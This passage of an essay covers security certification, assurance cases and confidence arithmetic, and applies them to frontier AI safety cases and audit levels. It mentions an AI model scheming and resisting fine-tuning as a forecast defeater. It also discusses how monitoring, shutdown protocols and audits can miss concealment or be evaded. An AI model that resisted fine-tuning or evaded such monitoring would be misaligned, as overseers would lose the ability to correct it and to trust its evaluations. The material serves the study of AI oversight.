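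Exact conformance removes the freedom that made the Windows certificate hard to interpret. Two firewalls certified under the same profile have the same core claims and have passed the same kinds of tests, so a buyer can compare them without reading two security targets. Functions and assurance are bundled again, as they were in the Orange Book, but each type of product has its own bundle. A maker can't earn a higher grade by showing more than the profile requires.

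Fixed tests are good at catching false claims. In one of Patel's examples, a security target lists twelve combinations of encryption algorithms, but the evaluator connects to the device and finds only nine. The tests are weaker where a product is hard to test. An evaluator can easily check how a device handles incoming connections, because the evaluator's own computer starts them. The device has to start outgoing connections itself, and some devices offer hardly any way to control that. The tests also cover one requirement at a time, so they can miss a fault that appears only when two functions interact. The certificate records the same pass whether a requirement was tested thoroughly or barely. Separate evidence grades for each requirement would show the difference.

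The search for vulnerabilities is narrower than buyers tend to imagine. Evaluators search public sources for known flaws that might apply to the product, then test whether they do. They assume an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. If the maker hasn't disclosed that the product contains an outdated encryption library, the search can miss every published flaw in that library.

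A certificate also covers only one exact version and configuration. When the maker releases a security patch, the customer can either install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with a known vulnerability. The scheme has procedures for extending a certificate to small updates, but they take longer than attackers need to exploit the vulnerability. The patched version is then safer to run, even though the certified version has the better evidence grade.

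Patel worked at one laboratory under the American scheme from 2019 to 2021, and makes no claim about how common each failure is. His account is good evidence of how these failures happen, but not of how often they happen.

### Europe's three levels

The European Union has kept graded levels but defines them partly by the attacker. Its Cybersecurity Act of 2019 sets out three:

| Level | Risks it is meant to address | Least the evaluation must include |
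|---|---|---|
| **Basic** | Known basic risks | A review of the technical documentation |
| **Substantial** | Known risks, and attackers with limited skills and resources | A check for publicly known vulnerabilities, and tests of the security functions |
| **High** | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | The same, plus penetration testing |

Under the Act, the level should match the risk of the product's intended use, similar to the aircraft approach. A scheme may let makers assess their own products at the basic level, much as a drone operator can declare a measure at low assurance.

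EUCC, the European scheme based on the Common Criteria, has applied since February 2025 and issues certificates only at "substantial" and "high". The level depends on the depth of the vulnerability analysis. The analysis in today's level 4 package is deep enough for "high", so a product with claims as modest as those of Windows 2000 could in principle carry that label. "High" sounds even more like a measure of protection than "level 4" did, but the certificate still covers only what is in the security target.

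In July 2026, the network equipment maker H3C (2026) announced a "substantial" certificate for its wireless controllers and access points, and said that only a limited number of network products had one. In its press release, H3C calls the evaluation rigorous and the products secure and trusted, but doesn't mention which attackers or conditions the evaluation assumed. The release links to the official certificate page, which gives buyers more help than most had in 2002.

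The scheme may soon matter to far more people. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency has drafted rules requiring EUCC certificates for the most critical parts of Europe's digital identity wallets, with other schemes covering the rest. No wallet had been certified in early 2026. In January 2026, the European Commission also proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act. Help Net Security's *EU tightens cybersecurity rules for tech supply chains* (2026) reports that the revision would give officials 12 months by default to develop a new certification scheme and let companies use certificates voluntarily to show that they comply with EU law. Companies could also have their overall security certified, as well as their products, though overall security would be much harder to define in a security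 target.

### Whether certified products have fewer flaws

The largest study of the question comes from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. They wrote a program that matched the certified products by maker, name and version to entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. They checked a sample of 100 matched certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

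They found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates and 274 of the archived ones, or about 7% of the total. This is a lower limit, because the program could link only 13% of certificates to any product listed in the database. About 41% of the vulnerabilities had been public before the product was certified. Some makers had presumably patched them by then, but the certification documents often don't include this information.

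They then tested whether products with higher assurance had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities during the life of the certificate. They used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no association:

| Assurance measure | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
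| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Control of product versions | −0.08 | −0.35 |

A higher overall level was associated with practically no reduction in the number of known flaws, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. It was associated with less severe flaws. Janovsky and colleagues call the associations with severity strong, but this is an overstatement, because a correlation of −0.28 means that the level accounts for about 8% of the variation in severity ranks.

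Even that may not result from the checking. A product with no known flaws has no average severity, so the severity figures presumably rest on a few hundred products at most. Makers of different kinds of product tend to choose different levels, and a small device with one function is likely to have different flaws from a large operating system. Popular products also attract more researchers, who find more flaws. The study excluded smartcards, many of which hold high-level certificates, because their makers rarely report flaws to the database. Most importantly, it had no comparison group of similar products without certificates, so it can't show whether certification makes products safer. The most common types of flaw it found were similar to those in open-source software.

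High-level certificates have failed in individual cases. In 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a weakness that let attackers work out private keys generated by certain Infineon chips, including some certified at high levels. Evaluators had tested those chips against highly skilled attackers but missed the weakness. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found another 119 that referred to those 16. Not all 119 products were necessarily vulnerable, but many makers had built on the same certified parts, so one missed flaw could spread to all of them.

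Less visible failures come from what an evaluation excludes. A Norwegian certificate for a network camera was based on the assumption that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to the local network, so the evaluators probably never tested the camera's network interface. Janovsky and colleagues also read 25 official updates to certificates for products in which vulnerabilities had appeared. One fixed three flaws that had been public since before the product was certified three years earlier. Several others stated that the new flaws were outside the part of the product the certificate covered. The reasoning was in a separate impact analysis, which the scheme keeps confidential.

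## Assurance cases and confidence in their claims

An assurance case is a document that sets out a claim about a system, an argument for the claim, and the evidence supporting the argument. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is that the system is safe. Because the reasoning is given in full, a reader who disagrees can point to the step that fails, which the buyer of a certified product can't do from a level or a pass alone.

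Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The regulator sets a safety goal, and the operator has to show how it meets the goal. The operating safety case that British drone operators wrote until 2025 worked much the same way.

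### A small case for a parachute

Suppose an operator wants to claim that a drone's parachute prevents at least 90% of the deaths that crashes would otherwise cause. A small case for that claim could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| **Top claim** | The parachute prevents at least 90% of deaths |
| **Argument** | It prevents a death if it opens and then softens the impact enough, and 0.95 × 0.95 is just over 0.90 |
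| **Subclaim 1** | It opens in at least 95% of failures |
| **Subclaim 2** | When it opens, it prevents at least 95% of deaths |
| **Evidence for 1** | 59 test drops without a failure |
| **Evidence for 2** | Impact tests with dummies at the descent speed |
| **Assumption** | The test drops resemble real failures |

Fifty-nine drops without a failure support the first subclaim with 95% confidence. The argument also depends on the assumption, missing from the table, that a parachute that opens badly makes the crash no deadlier than having no parachute. If a half-open canopy can carry the drone sideways into a crowd, both subclaims may be true and the top claim false. Writing the argument down helps people find gaps like this when they look for them.

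A real assurance case can contain hundreds of claims. Engineers usually draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

### A second argument about each link

The table doesn't show how far to trust any of its steps. The operator might have dropped the parachute from a level drone on a calm day, whereas real failures leave the drone tumbling. Writers used to address such doubts in the same tree as the claims about the system, which made the trees long and hard to review. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon proposed addressing these doubts in an argument separate from the claims about the system.

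The safety argument contains only statements about the system, its hazards and the measures against them. A separate confidence argument justifies trust in each link of the safety argument. A link can run from lower claims to a higher one, from evidence to a claim, or from a claim to the context it relies on. The writer marks each link with an "assurance claim point", which refers the reader to a short argument about that link alone. There the writer gives reasons to trust the link, lists the remaining gaps in knowledge, and explains why they are tolerable.

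To support the link between the 59 drops and the first subclaim, the operator could write that 40 of the drops began with the drone tumbling and that an outside engineer chose the wind conditions. If nobody has tested the parachute in freezing rain, the operator could make that gap tolerable by not flying in such weather.

The split resembles the two grades in the drone rules. The safety argument shows how much protection there is, and the confidence argument shows how well anyone knows it. But JARUS gives a whole measure one assurance grade, whereas this method assesses each link separately, so a reviewer can see that the drops are convincing but the dummy tests provide little evidence. The method has no rule for combining these assessments, so a regulator deciding whether to approve the flight still has to judge the whole. The confidence argument also rests on claims that could be questioned,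 and writers have to stop justifying them at some point, usually when reviewers stop asking questions.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield, who helped derive the bound x + y − xy, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International introduced a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), after seeing traditional cases work poorly for systems driven by machine learning. They want confidence to be "indefeasible", meaning that they can't conceive of any new information that would change the verdict. Their *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) approaches this from four directions: the logic of the argument, the search for doubts, the risks that remain, and probability.

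The logic comes first. Writers build the argument from only five types of step, and at nearly every step the lower claims together must guarantee the higher one. If they don't, the writer adds a side-claim that states the missing condition. In the parachute case, the side-claim would be that a badly opened canopy does no extra harm. The operator then has to support the side-claim like any other claim.

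The claims at the bottom of the tree rest on tests and records, so logic can't establish them. An assessor weighs this evidence by how much it changed the probability of the claim. One assessor might be 90% sure that the parachute opens reliably before the drops and 95% sure after them. Another might go from 40% to 95%. They end up equally confident, but the drops raised the second assessor's confidence far more, because the first already had most of theirs beforehand.

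The same reasoning shows when a second test is worth running. Suppose the first tests leave an assessor 80% confident. The parachute would pass a different kind of test 95% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, so a pass raises the assessor's confidence to 95%. Repeating the first tests leaves it at 80%, because the parachute would pass the repeat equally often whether or not the claim is true. Once the evidence is weighty enough, the assessor treats the claim as true when assessing the argument's logic. Bloomfield and Rushby don't say how much weight is enough, presumably because it depends on what could go wrong.

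An argument can also add to what testing shows. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, a system that has run for n hours without a failure has only about an even chance of running for another n without one, if nobody knows anything else about it. Certifiers usually know more, such as how the engineers built and checked the system, and they have to write this down in an assurance case.

The next step is to search for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine part of the case. Some contradict a claim directly, such as another operator's records showing that the same parachute failed in 8 of 40 crashes. Others cast doubt on the evidence, such as a discovery that the technician didn't log every failure. A third type concerns whether sound evidence supports the claim, as when all 59 drops were genuine but took place in calm air. Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it affects and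 every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. The writer has to refute the defeater, change the system or the case, or get somebody to accept the doubt explicitly as a residual risk.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow a probability for the whole case only after this. The assessor assigns a confidence to each piece of evidence and each side-claim, then combines them up the tree by multiplying the confidences or adding the doubts.

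### The dispute over a number for the whole case

Many safety engineers object to that last step. In 2017 Patrick Graydon, one of the four who had proposed separate confidence arguments, and Michael Holloway published *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a review of twelve methods. By Bloomfield and Rushby's count, five used Bayesian networks, which link claims through conditional probabilities, and five used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, which lets an assessor assign some belief to "don't know". The inventors had mostly supported their methods with an example in which the answer looked reasonable. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and got answers that looked unreasonable.

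Suppose a machine has ten hazards and a method averages the confidence that each is under control. If confidence is 95% for nine of them and zero for the tenth, because there is no evidence that it is controlled, the average is 85.5%. That looks respectable even though the tenth hazard could kill someone.

The counterexamples show that a formula can give a bad answer without any sign of an error. They don't show how often this happens in practice, but Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on the inventors, who had rarely tested their methods in experiments or against historical cases. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to field a critical system. An earlier review, *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015), had also criticized inventors for not justifying their formulas for passing confidence up the tree.

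Bloomfield and Rushby expect their own method to escape the criticism, because they calculate a probability only for a case that has already passed the checks on logic and defeaters, and because their arithmetic is cautious. This answers the example of the ten hazards, since a case with nothing to support its claim about the tenth fails before anyone calculates a probability. But the method still lacks validation, because nobody has compared the calculated confidences with how often such cases turn out to be right.

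Their method can also give a more careful argument a lower score. An engineer who covers a point in one step with 95% confidence gets 95%, while one who splits it into five smaller steps, each with 98% confidence, gets only 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the figure by hand to allow for this, but that puts judgement back into a calculation meant to discipline it. They also warn, probably rightly, that the absolute values mean little and that people should use them mainly to compare versions of an argument, for example to see which improvement would help most.

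Practitioners are also wary of numerical methods. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). Thirteen took a negative view of these methods, one took a positive view, and five had no clear opinion. At most two said that any one of the main numerical methods gave them confidence, so many of the critics had probably never used one.

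An older alternative is to count how many defeaters, or doubts, the analyst has resolved. An analyst who has resolved 28 of 30 reports "28|30". The notation makes clear what was counted, but a lazy analyst who thought of only two doubts and resolved both can report "2|2", which looks better.

Work on numerical methods has continued. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use three numbers for each claim in place of one. With r pieces of evidence for the claim and s against it, they are usually:

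belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

If nobody has tested a parachute, belief and disbelief are both 0 and uncertainty is 1. If tests have given four good results and four bad ones, belief and disbelief are 0.4 each and uncertainty is 0.2. With no prior leaning either way, a single probability would be 50% in both cases and hide the difference between mixed evidence and none. The three numbers therefore keep some of the information that two separate grades preserve. Herd and colleagues also assign numbers to each link, so an assessor could take them from the kind of confidence argument that Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon proposed. But somebody has to decide what counts as one piece of evidence. Herd and colleagues also illustrate the method with a simple example, the kind of support that Graydon and Holloway found too weak.

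### A claim that a model can't do serious harm

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an AI model. They worked in a taskforce run by the British organisation Arcadia Impact and started from a 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues. The template's top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This is supported by an inability argument, meaning that the model is too weak to cause the harm even without safeguards. Barrett and colleagues thought this argument suited the models of the time and expected stronger ones to need other arguments, such as that controls prevent a capable model from doing harm.

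The top claim has two parts. One is that the model wouldn't help attackers to carry out known types of cyberattack, which a developer can test. The other is that it poses no risk of new types. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on spotting them after release. Barrett and colleagues expanded this part into a hypothetical promise that the developer will detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. That promise depends on three steps, and they gave each part an invented confidence:

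| Claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim about that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The developer revises the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The developer takes the model offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A seventh component, the side-claim that the three steps follow one another without delay, has a confidence of 0.8. The side-claim in the last row is that a successful rehearsal of the emergency shutdown resembles a real shutdown. Barrett and colleagues gave it the defeater that executives under commercial pressure might not follow the protocol. The defeater for the first row is that new attacks have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks.

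Before calculating, they separate confidence in a claim from any probability the claim itself contains, since the two are easy to confuse. If a forecaster says that tomorrow will be sunny, and such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, the forecast is the claim and 95% is the confidence in it. A developer might claim that the chance of the model causing more than $1 billion of damage is at most 2%, and be 95% confident in the argument for that figure. By the worst-case bound from the parachute example, a reader who accepts both figures should allow for a chance of up to about 7% of that much damage.

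As with the integrity levels, a developer can be more confident in a claim that cyber risk is limited than in a claim that there is none. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend stating the probability in the claim itself where possible. The writer then has to argue for that probability from the details of the system, whereas the confidence calculation uses the same arithmetic for every system.

### Why 95% needs 99.3%

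Multiplying the seven confidences gives 0.17. The other method adds up the doubts (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2) and subtracts the total from 1. The total is 1.5, so the result is below zero and the method supports no confidence.

Barrett and colleagues then asked how good the components would have to be for 95% confidence overall. If all seven have the same confidence c, the two methods require:

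c⁷ = 0.95, so c ≈ 0.9927

1 − 7(1 − c) = 0.95, so c ≈ 0.9929

For seven components to give about 95% confidence overall, each needs about 99.3%, whether we multiply the confidences (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952) or add the doubts (1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951). Each component could then be wrong only about once in 140 times, including the prediction that executives will switch off a profitable product within a day. These seven components are a small fragment of the whole case. With a hundred components at 99.3%, multiplying gives about 50% confidence overall and adding the doubts gives 30%.

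The product is exact only if the doubts are independent. The sum of doubts doesn't need this assumption, though Barrett and colleagues write that it does. The chance that at least one component is false never exceeds the sum of the separate chances, however the components are related.

Overall confidence depends a good deal on how much the doubts about the components overlap. The same budget and staff may support monitoring, revision and shutdown, so one round of cuts could make all three fail together. Overlap like this makes the total doubt smaller than the sum of the individual doubts. If the largest doubt contains all the others, overall confidence equals that of the weakest component. For the invented figures, the confidence that all seven components hold could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 60%. For seven components at 99.3% each, it lies between 95.1% and 99.3%.

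The upper end of that range is the minimum rule from the drone regulations. Grading a chain of necessary steps by its weakest step assumes the most favourable kind of dependence between the steps. This can understate the total doubt by a factor of up to two with two grades, and up to a hundred with a hundred components.

Both methods also assume that the top claim holds only if every subclaim does. If monitoring takes two days but the revision takes only three, the developer still has two days left to take the model offline, and the seven-day promise holds even though one subclaim is false. The calculation counts this case as a failure, so the true confidence in the promise may be higher than the calculated figure.

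Barrett and colleagues suggest that it might help to support a claim with several arguments, any one of which is enough. Two independent arguments with 80% confidence each would give 96% confidence in the claim, but if both rest on the same mistaken assumption, the figure could be as low as 80%. Assuming independence is therefore risky here because it can overstate confidence, whereas it was cautious for a chain whose steps share their weaknesses. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, have since proposed a method that treats subclaims differently according to how dependent and how diverse they are. It addresses the right weakness, but it too will need testing on real cases.

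### Fifty forecasters from one model

Some of the confidences are forecasts about people. The Delphi method is an established way to get forecasts, in which experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise. Barrett and colleagues had no time to recruit experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2024. They gave the copies 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability, and the rounds continued until the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points, or for five rounds at most. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed less between rounds.

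The first test of this used 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended and since resolved. The model's forecasts were better calibrated than the site's, meaning that events it gave a 30% chance, for instance, happened closer to 30% of the time. But good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If 40% of the questions resolved "yes", a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell the questions apart. The model's answers were in fact less extreme than the site's. However, the people on Metaculus sometimes had more than six months of extra news, which put the model at a disadvantage.

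They then asked for the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template would stand:

| Defeater | Probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data sets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons to avoid shutdowns | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure bias the tasks | 66% |
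| Developers can't see how others enhance the model | 62% |
| The model schemes and resists fine-tuning | 19% |

If these doubts were independent, the chance that none of them holds would be about one in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove or reduce most of the doubts, so the figure applies to a template, not a finished case.

Over ten runs, the answers for each defeater varied by only four to seven percentage points. Barrett and colleagues consider this a strength of the method, because an outsider can repeat the procedure and get nearly the same number. But repeatable answers can still be wrong. The 50 "experts" are copies of one model with the same training and blind spots, and calling one copy an economist doesn't give it different information, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Seven of the eight answers lie within eleven points of each other, which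 could mean that the doubts are about equally serious or that the model answers roughly two in three for anything that sounds plausible. For now, Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts, perhaps with help from models.

They also propose a score for deciding which defeater to investigate first. With equal weights, the score is the probability that the defeater stands plus the confidence gained by refuting it, divided by the effort. In their example, the doubt about unnoticed attacks scores 1.38 and the doubt about executives scores 0.85. The confidence gained is only 0.08 and 0.03 respectively, so it hardly affects the scores. A likely defeater could therefore rank first even if refuting it would add no confidence in the top claim. Multiplying the two quantities instead of adding them would avoid this.

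### Doubts that nobody can size up

If doubt remains about whether monitoring would catch a new type of attack, Assurance 2.0 requires somebody to assess the risk before accepting it. But the template relied on monitoring because nobody could say what the attack would be, and an assessor can't easily estimate the harm from an unknown attack that unknown methods might miss. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that society could recover from the attack, a claim that people could at least investigate.

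Barrett and colleagues also don't think that the developer's own staff can find all the defeaters. People who write a safety case for their employer want to reach a particular answer, so the paper recommends outside challengers who try to break the case, and compares the two sides to defence and prosecution lawyers. It mentions an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. The comparison with lawyers works only if the challengers can see the evidence, and not just the documents that the developer chooses to hand over.

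They recommend giving the executive who has to decide a picture that shows at least the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of agreement among outside experts, and the calculated confidence. The calculated confidence is low in their mock-up, and they say this may well be the result for a realistic case today. An executive might reasonably ask whether the model is unsafe or the calculation is too harsh. The executive can't tell which from the picture, but can start by looking at the other three ratings.

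The same taskforce has since used Assurance 2.0 for an outside review of Google DeepMind's inability case, as Rushby reports on the method's home page.

### Two judgments about an AI system

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that every assurance case should end with a judgment of how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. For example, a case might conclude with 95% confidence that the system's failure rate is below one in a billion per hour. If either the safety or the confidence is too low for the harm at stake, they say engineers should change the design.

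A simple monitor of the kind EASA suggests for neural networks can improve both a system's safety and confidence in that safety. Adding a second system built by another team probably makes failures rarer too, but it raises confidence much less because it is hard to show how often the two systems would fail together. A designer who looked only at safety might see little reason to prefer one option over the other.

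Bloomfield and Rushby think AI developers are weak on the second judgment. Nobody understands in detail how a large model produces its answers, so developers test it from the outside, with random tests or by having people try to make it misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby say these methods give "very low confidence". They don't quantify it, and some outside testing is much more thorough than the rest, but an engineer who can't see the mechanism has little basis for extending the results to untested conditions.

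In one of their examples, a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. This is a much stronger argument than calculating that an explosion is unlikely in a core that does contain enough. Physicists know how much material a bomb needs and can measure what is in the core. An inability argument about AI also depends on the model lacking what the harm requires, but the developer infers this from poor test scores, which might instead reflect poor tests.

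Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that safety depends on where people use a system, which the makers of general-purpose models don't know in advance. They suggest working through representative uses in detail. They also suggest that evaluators consider how bad a wrong decision to deploy would be, including whether anyone could reverse it. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall downloaded copies, so releasing a model for download calls for more confidence than hosting the same model.

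### Arguments in place of integrity levels

The integrity levels of IEC 61508 let an engineer look up which methods to use. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, considered extending those tables to machine learning and concluded that it would hardly work. The tables never state how much each software method reduces failures, so nobody can say what an equivalent method for a neural network would have to achieve. And the target rates are out of reach, as Lohn's figures for aircraft also suggest. Adler and Klaes put the error rates of common classifiers between one in 10 and one in 1,000, while level 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000 uses. (Their figures are from 2022, and the rate depends heavily on the task.)

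They propose that the manufacturer choose measures for the particular system and argue in an assurance case that these are enough. For example, the designers of a robot that steers around people in a work yard must assume who will be there and how fast they move. If the designers didn't think of cyclists, the robot can follow its specification perfectly and still hit one. An auditor with a table checks that the designers used an approved method for finding such assumptions, while an auditor with an assurance case can also ask why the designers believe their list is complete.

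Adler and Klaes also want suppliers to write cases that fit together. The maker of an infrared camera might guarantee that it detects workers if their clothing lets enough heat through, and the factory then has to control what its workers wear. Similarly, the developer of a general-purpose AI model could state the conditions under which its claims hold, and the company building a product on the model would show that it meets them.

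An argument doesn't make the classifier more accurate, though. A classifier that errs once in 1,000 times still falls short of level 4 by a factor of at least ten, and the manufacturer has to make up the difference in another way, perhaps by making the robot slow down near people. The assurance case shows whether the manufacturer has done so. Adler and Klaes also give up the consistency of tables, since two auditors using the same table will usually reach the same result. They may disagree about a long argument, and the manufacturer has more room to persuade them.

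### Safety engineers against alignment researchers

Researchers concerned with the risks of advanced AI took up safety cases in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety policies. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that these researchers use the name but omit much of the method.

Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that safety cases for AI models mostly concern the decision to release a finished model. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they didn't crash in tests. They want AI developers' cases to cover earlier decisions too, such as changes in training that limit what a model knows about weapons.

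This seems right about what a good case should contain, but it may be harder to put into practice than the comparison suggests. An aircraft designer who adds a second hydraulic system knows what the change does, whereas an AI developer who removes dangerous material from the training data still has to test whether the model learned the same things some other way. Evidence about development can strengthen the case, but the case will probably still depend heavily on tests until developers can predict the effects of training more precisely.

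They also find a gap in the template by Goemans and colleagues, which puts evidence directly under the claim that a model poses no risk of new types of attack, with no argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues had in effect supplied an argument a year earlier with their seven components, and the result shows why this step matters. The claim looked complete with only evidence under it, but the written-out argument depended on executives acting against their commercial interest within a day.

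Another objection concerns "risk cases", which are arguments that a system is dangerous. One influential AI paper suggests reviewing these alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that the British Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors had meant them to replace safety cases. That history doesn't show that an opposing argument is useless. Bloomfield and Rushby, who also come from safety engineering, recommend counter-cases as a remedy for one-sided thinking, so the disagreement isn't simply between AI researchers and safety engineers.

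Feakins and colleagues warn that AI companies could end up with "paper safety", documents used to approve what the company had already decided to do. Safety engineers have seen this problem before. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had missed the danger.

Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who say there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating. Industries have adopted them because the idea looks sensible. Habli also co-wrote the demand that AI researchers follow established practice more closely, but that demand is weaker because nobody has shown how much the practice helps. AI offers an unusually good chance to measure this. Testers could plant known faults in several copies of a model, give some reviewers a full assurance case and others only the raw test results, and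 count how many faults each group finds.

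## Audit levels and scores for AI companies

An assurance case sets out a company's reasoning, but outsiders can't tell whether the evidence is complete, or even real, without inspecting the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can trust an outside audit of a leading AI company. Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, published the paper in January 2026 when he launched AVERI, a nonprofit institute that calls for such audits (Fortune, 2026).

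### Four levels of confidence

Each level adds to the access and methods of the one below it:

| | Level 1, limited | Level 2, moderate | Level 3, high | Level 4, very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| **Access** | Several versions of the model, from the outside, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, full safety cases, staff in several departments | All models' internals, training data, detailed records of computing use, any person or decision | Tamper-evident logs across the company, and visits at short notice |
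| **Methods** | Private tests for dangerous abilities, brief attempts to break the safeguards, a review of documents | Repeating some of the company's tests, longer attacks on safeguards, checking that the audited model is the one in use | Automated monitoring of models and computing use, review of major decisions as they happen | Checks on the hardware, several independent teams, attempts to defeat the monitoring itself |
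| **Example conclusion** | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | The company's tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its own release rules | The company has run no undisclosed training above an agreed size | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to evade them |
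| **Cannot detect** | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample, secret models, sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring or hardware, collusion between several parties | Evasion methods and cryptographic flaws that nobody knows about yet |

At level 1, auditors largely trust the company's statements. From level 2 up, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, though at level 2 they still assume that their samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. Audits at the first two levels can therefore catch mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch fraud. Level 3 audits should catch most concealment. Level 4 is for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side may suspect the other of cheating.

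Auditors are also more independent at higher levels. At level 3 the audited company may no longer pay the auditor, which removes the incentive that British drone assessors have to please the applicants who pay them. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2, and that levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They want the most advanced companies to reach level 2 soon.

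The levels grade evidence, and the scheme has no grade for protection. A reader who takes "level 3" to mean "safer" makes the same mistake as the buyers who read the Windows certificate as a security score. JARUS's criteria for drones set how much a parachute has to reduce the risk, whereas AI auditors would compare a company with its own policies, the regulations and industry best practice. An auditor can be very confident that a company meets all of these standards even if they are lax.

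Brundage and colleagues expect companies to fix many problems before the auditor reports, so the published results will probably look good in any case. The fixes are good for safety, but the good results make it even easier to take a high level as praise.

The four example conclusions also differ in what they cover. The level 1 conclusion is about what one system can do, while the level 3 conclusion is about all the training a company has run. A company that moves from level 1 to level 3 therefore gets a broader claim as well as more confidence, and a reader can't separate the two. With the safety integrity levels, an assessor could say how confident the same evidence made them in a stronger claim and in a weaker one. Similarly, an AI auditor could say how confident each level of checking would make them in a single claim, such as "the filters stop 99% of dangerous requests".

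The levels also have no probabilities attached. A level 3 conclusion is "highly likely to be true", which could mean 90% or 99%. If the claimed risk is small, the risk a reader should allow for under the worst-case bound x + y − xy is nearly ten times higher at 90% than at 99%.

### Right about the system, wrong about the company

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole from a part or a simplified version of it. They describe four ways it can happen.

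A company may choose to audit only its most visible system, such as a well-guarded public chatbot, while its engineers work every day with an internal version that has wider permissions and fewer filters. A good report on the chatbot shows nothing about the internal version.

An audit can also become outdated through configuration drift. A model's behaviour in use depends on its standing instructions, its filters, the tools it can reach, and the rules that decide which model answers which request. The company can change any of these without changing the model itself. Suppose the auditor tested a filter that stopped 99% of dangerous requests, and the company later relaxes it to 95% because customers complained about false alarms. Five times as many dangerous requests now get through, and the audit report is accurate only for settings that customers no longer use.

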